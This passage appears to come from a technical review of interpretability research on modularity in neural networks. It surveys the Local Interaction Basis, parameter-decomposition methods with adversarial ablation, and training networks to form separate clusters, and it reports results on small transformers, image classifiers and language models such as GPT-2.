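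Bushnaq and his co-authors did not conclude that modular networks have the fewest effective parameters overall. Their calculation holds fixed the parameters that connect the modules, and changing those might open up further free directions that it doesn't count. There might also be many more non-modular solutions than modular ones, or no modular solution with low loss. They knew of no compelling reason for non-modular networks to have a compensating advantage, but the question still has to be tested by experiment. In the retina experiments, the team's genetic algorithm never found the modular solutions, which is a reason for caution.

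### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version of these ideas in *The Local Interaction Basis*. They first replaced the neurons in each layer with a new set of directions, using principal component analysis (PCA) to find combinations of neurons that vary independently over the data. They dropped the combinations that hardly vary and rescaled the others to vary equally. This step removes the silent neuron that would have broken the 2022 procedure, because its activation never changes.

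Then, working backwards from the output, they calculated how much each direction in a layer affects the features of the next layer. They dropped directions with no effect and rotated the others to make the interactions between adjacent layers as sparse as possible, so that each feature would affect only a few others. They had a proof that the rotation achieves this for networks with linear layers, but no proof for ordinary networks. Finally, they scaled each feature by its importance to the next layer.

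To measure the interactions, they used integrated gradients. For each input, this method scales a layer's activations up from zero to their actual values and adds up the influence of one feature on a feature in the next layer along the way. The researchers then took the root mean square of these influences over the data. The 2022 formula would have set each feature to values taken from other inputs, whereas this method considers only activations between zero and their actual values.

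For the last step they returned to the Q-score. Ideally they would have counted the nodes one has to remove to disconnect two modules, but that takes too much computation. Instead, they set the strength of each edge to log(E/E₀), where E is the measured interaction and E₀ is the smallest interaction the network needs to stay accurate. A standard algorithm then searched for the partition with the highest Q. Maximizing Q also rules out treating the whole network as one module, since that partition scores zero. They had earlier objected that Q ignores what a network does when it runs, but this applied less here because the edges now measured effects on activations. They still described the analysis as a first proof of concept.

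They tried it on five small transformers trained from different random starts to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies. Features of different frequencies should interact little, so a good method should find roughly one module per frequency. In one of the five networks, the modules mostly separated the main frequencies. The researchers had picked this network as their simplest and clearest case, and they had tuned the search algorithm for it by lowering the resolution from its default of 1 to 0.5. The modules in the other networks were less clear, and the researchers concluded that the algorithm did not reliably find the right modules.

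The features were a modest improvement on PCA. Across the five networks, the middle layer had about 14 features under PCA that were irrelevant to the output, compared with 3 in the new basis. The researchers also deleted interactions, weakest first, until accuracy fell below 99.9%. In the attention layer, the new basis needed fewer interactions than PCA in all five networks, but in the following layer it needed fewer in only three. The new features were no more likely than PCA's to represent a single frequency.

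The results were better for five small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. These had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classified about 47% of test images correctly. In every layer of every network, the new basis needed fewer interactions than PCA. In one network, 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

In a drawing of that network's interaction graph, the researchers noticed a chain of strong edges that seemed to distinguish animals from vehicles. The new basis isolated this distinction in a single direction in each layer, while PCA spread it over several. When they set each image's value along that direction to the average for its true category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that they had understood the feature. However, they found it by looking at the graph, so the result is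 little evidence that the Q-score can find modules automatically.

The method failed on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its word embeddings. The four most important directions in a typical layer tracked a word's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning, and PCA gave similar results. In both the new basis and the PCA basis, the researchers could delete 80 to 95% of the interactions before the loss rose by 0.1, which they considered a large increase. The new basis was slightly sparser in some layers. They found no evidence of modularity in the interaction graphs of GPT-2 small or of a much smaller language model, TinyStories-1M.

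Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that their method was wrong to assume that a layer has at most as many features as dimensions, which for GPT-2 small is 768. A language model may represent many more features than that if only a few are active at once, which is known as superposition. Each of the 768 directions would then mix many features and appear to interact with almost everything. The researchers had known of this possibility but chose to test the simpler assumption first. If their suspicion is right, the experiment shows little about whether GPT-2 small has modules, because the nodes in its graph were mixtures of features rather than individual features.

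Later work supports part of this explanation. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used small auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. They trained one on a layer's inputs and another on its outputs, with a penalty on the strength of interactions between the two sets of features. In language models of up to 410 million parameters, with 32 or 64 times as many features as dimensions, this greatly reduced the number of strong interactions and made the reconstructed activations only slightly less accurate. Interactions were also much sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, so the penalty alone can't explain the result. But the method covered one layer at a time, and the researchers did not try to group the features into modules. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025)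 instead applied the work on free directions to a search for separate mechanisms among the parameters themselves.

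## Splitting parameters and clustering neurons: work up to 2026

The Local Interaction Basis failed on language models, possibly because it allowed each layer no more features than dimensions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, by Bushnaq and several of the same co-authors, divides up a network's parameters instead of its neurons or features. The parameters form one long vector, which the researchers wanted to write as a sum of vectors, called parameter components, that would each carry out one mechanism. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. One component would hold that fact's contribution to each of those weights, and zeros everywhere else.

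Parameter components must add up to the network's parameters. The network should need as few components as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. A component is simple if its weight matrices have low rank, meaning their outputs vary in only a few independent directions.

One of the paper's toy models compresses five inputs into two dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Its weights form a matrix with two rows and five columns, which standard factorisation methods can split into at most two parts. But few inputs are active at once, and when only the third is active, the network uses only the third column. The natural components are therefore five matrices, each with one column of the original and zeros elsewhere. The method found all five, with directions almost exactly right but weights about 10% too small. Because it allows more components than dimensions,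 the method can in principle handle superposition.

This attribution-based method used gradients to estimate which components were needed for each input. Every component was as large as the whole network, so the method was practical only for toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the computation required by using subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix. Each subcomponent reads one direction in a layer's activations and writes to one direction in the output. They also trained small auxiliary networks to predict which subcomponents were needed for each input, and checked the predictions by weakening the other subcomponents by random amounts.

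Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried the stochastic method on GPT-2 small with two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing the one or two specific to an athlete's name made the model much less likely to name his sport, with little effect on the other sentence. With so little data, a decomposition can contain a computation that the model doesn't perform, so they added a training term to discourage this.

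### Adversarial ablation

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), written mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire, extended the approach to a whole language model. It added a condition called mechanistic faithfulness: on any input, removing unneeded components, in any combination and to any degree, should not change the network's behavior.

Without this condition, one could invent a separate component for each training input, design it to produce the right output for that input, and declare it unneeded for all others. Every output would be correct with the other components switched off, but the components would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. The new condition excludes such components because they interfere with one another when some of the unneeded ones stay on.

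To apply the condition, the researchers use an auxiliary network that gives each subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 at each token (a word or piece of a word). They must keep a subcomponent with importance 1 at full strength, but may multiply a subcomponent with importance 0 by any number from 0 to 1. They then run the altered model and measure how much its predictions differ from the original's.

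They can't try every combination, and random multipliers are unlikely to include the ones that cause the most error. So they also use an adversary, an optimisation procedure that adjusts the permitted multipliers to make the error as large as possible. Training changes the subcomponents and their importances to reduce this error, while a penalty keeps the importances low. If two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions and cancel, removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the output, so both count as needed.

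The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million were outside its word embeddings. The researchers split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them, or 2.1%, for each token.

The original model had a loss of 2.71 on held-out text. The loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents on and 2.84 with random ablation. With only the needed subcomponents on, it was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. So the needed subcomponents reproduce the model's general behaviour, but not the improvement it made during the rest of training.

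The adversary did much more damage. The divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents are therefore essential to the output, and whether a subcomponent counts as unneeded depends on how hard one searches for a harmful combination. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because a strong enough adversary can exploit random interference from parts of the network that really are unused. They have no satisfactory rule for how much robustness is enough.

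The researchers also varied the number of subcomponents available, from half the original number to four times as many. The number in use stayed about the same, which is evidence that the method doesn't just keep splitting mechanisms into smaller pieces. But runs with different random starts produced rather different subcomponents. The average similarity between each subcomponent and its closest counterpart in another run was 0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.01. The directions that subcomponents write to matched better, at 0.48. Features from per-layer transcoders, a common method that approximates each layer's output, scored 0.81 with their usual training.

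Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a space of equally good decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms. If so, their conditions don't determine a unique set of parts, and a definition of modules based on those conditions would need either another condition or a reason why the choice of decomposition doesn't matter.

### What the subcomponents do

Each attention layer in the model has six heads that work in parallel, and researchers have usually treated heads as the units to explain. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, most of the subcomponents that determine where a layer attends span several heads. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to the most recent tokens. The query subcomponent is necessary at 97% of tokens and the key subcomponent at almost 100%. Removing their interaction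 destroyed this attention in every head where it had been substantial.

The same query subcomponent also works with another key subcomponent to direct attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks. If the two behaviours belong to different modules, the shared subcomponent would belong to both, which is a problem for any definition that assigns each part of a network to exactly one module.

The researchers also traced individual predictions. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59 after "lost". With only six subcomponents switched on, the probability rose to 0.90. These six formed two intelligible pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other using the verb to predict a pronoun. But when the adversary could choose how much of everything else to switch off, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the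 adversary kept 150 subcomponents, which held the probability at 0.44. The researchers think that many published circuits, the parts of a network identified as responsible for a behaviour, have the same weakness as the set of six.

The researchers also rewrote one subcomponent by hand to make the model complete emoticons with an "o", as in a surprised face. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and the researchers admit that they chose a favourable case. They also acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly subcomponents influence one another but not what function connects them. Because they have no principled measure of simplicity, they use rank and frequency of use instead.

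### From subcomponents to mechanisms

A mechanism may need several subcomponents from different layers, so Bushnaq and colleagues also proposed a way to group them. It minimises the length of a description of what the network uses:

cost = Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often the network needs group i, and rᵢ is the group's total rank. Each time the network needs a group, one pays log₂ k bits to identify it and α for each rank-one piece in it. Merging two groups that always occur together saves a label. Merging two that occur separately means describing both whenever the network needs either. For two equally common subcomponents, merging pays if

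α < [c / (1 − c)] × log₂(k) / 2

where c is the probability that the network needs one given that it needs the other. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, the rule merges pairs for which c is above about 0.6. One group that the researchers found combined subcomponents from two attention layers, all of which the model needed mainly at opening angle brackets.

The procedure checks only whether the network needs subcomponents at the same token, so it misses mechanisms whose parts act at different tokens. The researchers did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because they could usually interpret subcomponents individually.

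More importantly for modularity, the procedure groups parts that are in use together, whether or not they interact. In the 2022 post's network for counting ducks and shadows, if shadows appear exactly when ducks do, c is 1 and the procedure merges the two counters, even if they never exchange information. The 2022 post proposed interventions to avoid this same confusion between shared and exchanged information.

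In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared this kind of grouping with alternatives. On 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms, grouping by joint use scored 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by similarity of effects on the output, which Mayner had expected to do better, scored −0.01. But the toy networks favour joint use because few of their inputs are active at once, so parts used together usually serve the same input. On 27 other decompositions with planted groups, joint use scored no better than chance and similarity of effects scored 0.36.

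The 67-million-parameter model has no known groups to recover, so Mayner tested how well its predictions were preserved with only some groups on. Groups based on joint use preserved them better than the alternatives. Mayner also planned to compare interactions, but the comparison was inconclusive because there were no suitable pairs. These results support joint use as a way to compress the model, but don't show that members of a group interact more with each other than with members of other groups.

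Bushnaq and colleagues call a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. They assume that typical networks are modular in this sense, since otherwise nobody could decompose them into separable parts. Two subnetworks that never communicate are perfectly modular by the 2022 standard, but not by this 2026 definition if both run on every input.

The researchers do not compare their method with the 2022 list of requirements, but it meets some of them. The method depends on what the network does, not just on its wiring. The neuron that never fires because of its large negative bias stays silent however much its incoming weight is weakened, so that weight never counts as needed. The method also handles the two ReLU neurons whose outputs cancel, because a single subcomponent can carry the signal to both. Weakening that subcomponent changes both outputs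 equally, so their difference stays at zero. The simplicity condition rules out treating the whole network as one component.

However, the method doesn't score how modular a network is or measure the total information that two groups exchange. It also doesn't partition the network, since several components can contribute to the same weight. The grouping procedure passes through every level from single subcomponents to the whole network, which could reveal modules within modules, but the researchers keep only one level.

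### Training networks to have separate clusters

Other researchers continued to cluster neurons, as Lange, Rolnick and Kording had done in 2022. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, asked what happens if training rewards separation. They assigned the neurons on each side of a weight matrix to clusters and defined clusterability as

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

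C is 1 if no weights connect different clusters, and about 1/k for k equal-sized clusters chosen at random. They first looked for clusters in ordinary trained networks, using a version of Filan and colleagues' spectral clustering. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the best division into two clusters had a C of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. They found similar results for Pythia-70M, a small language model, and concluded that the clusters were highly enmeshed.

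Like the normalised cut, C depends only on weights, so it can change when the network's behaviour doesn't. Suppose one ReLU neuron receives a weight of 2 from its own cluster, and another receives a weight of 1 from its own cluster and 1 from the other cluster. C is then 5/6. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged, but raises C to 401/402. A moderate value such as 0.6 is therefore weak evidence about how much two clusters communicate. A value of exactly 1 is more informative, because that layer then has no direct connections between clusters.

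Golechha and colleagues then subtracted λC from the usual training loss, with λ set to 40 in their reported results. They fixed the clusters in advance, usually as four equal blocks of neighbouring neurons, because starting from better clusters brought no lasting benefit. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly while every part of it became completely clusterable. They also fine-tuned the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Google's Gemma with the same reward. In GPT-2 and Pythia, they applied it only to the feedforward layers, so clusters could still exchange information through the rest of the model.

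The researchers tested whether the clusters had specialised by switching off one cluster at a time, and then all but one. In the CIFAR-10 classifier trained for separation, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in the ordinary classifier also specialised in particular classes. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a single cluster usually couldn't make the right prediction on its own, with or without the reward. Gemma's clusters hardly specialised in different kinds of chemistry problem. Training for separation made circuits smaller in the CIFAR-10 classifier, which should make them easier to find and study.

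Golechha and colleagues' experiment resembles Wentworth's test for a True Name, though they were not looking for one. Optimising hard for clusterability produced smaller circuits, at least in the image classifier, but not more specialised clusters. The researchers caution that the clusters may have specialised at a level of detail their tests did not examine.
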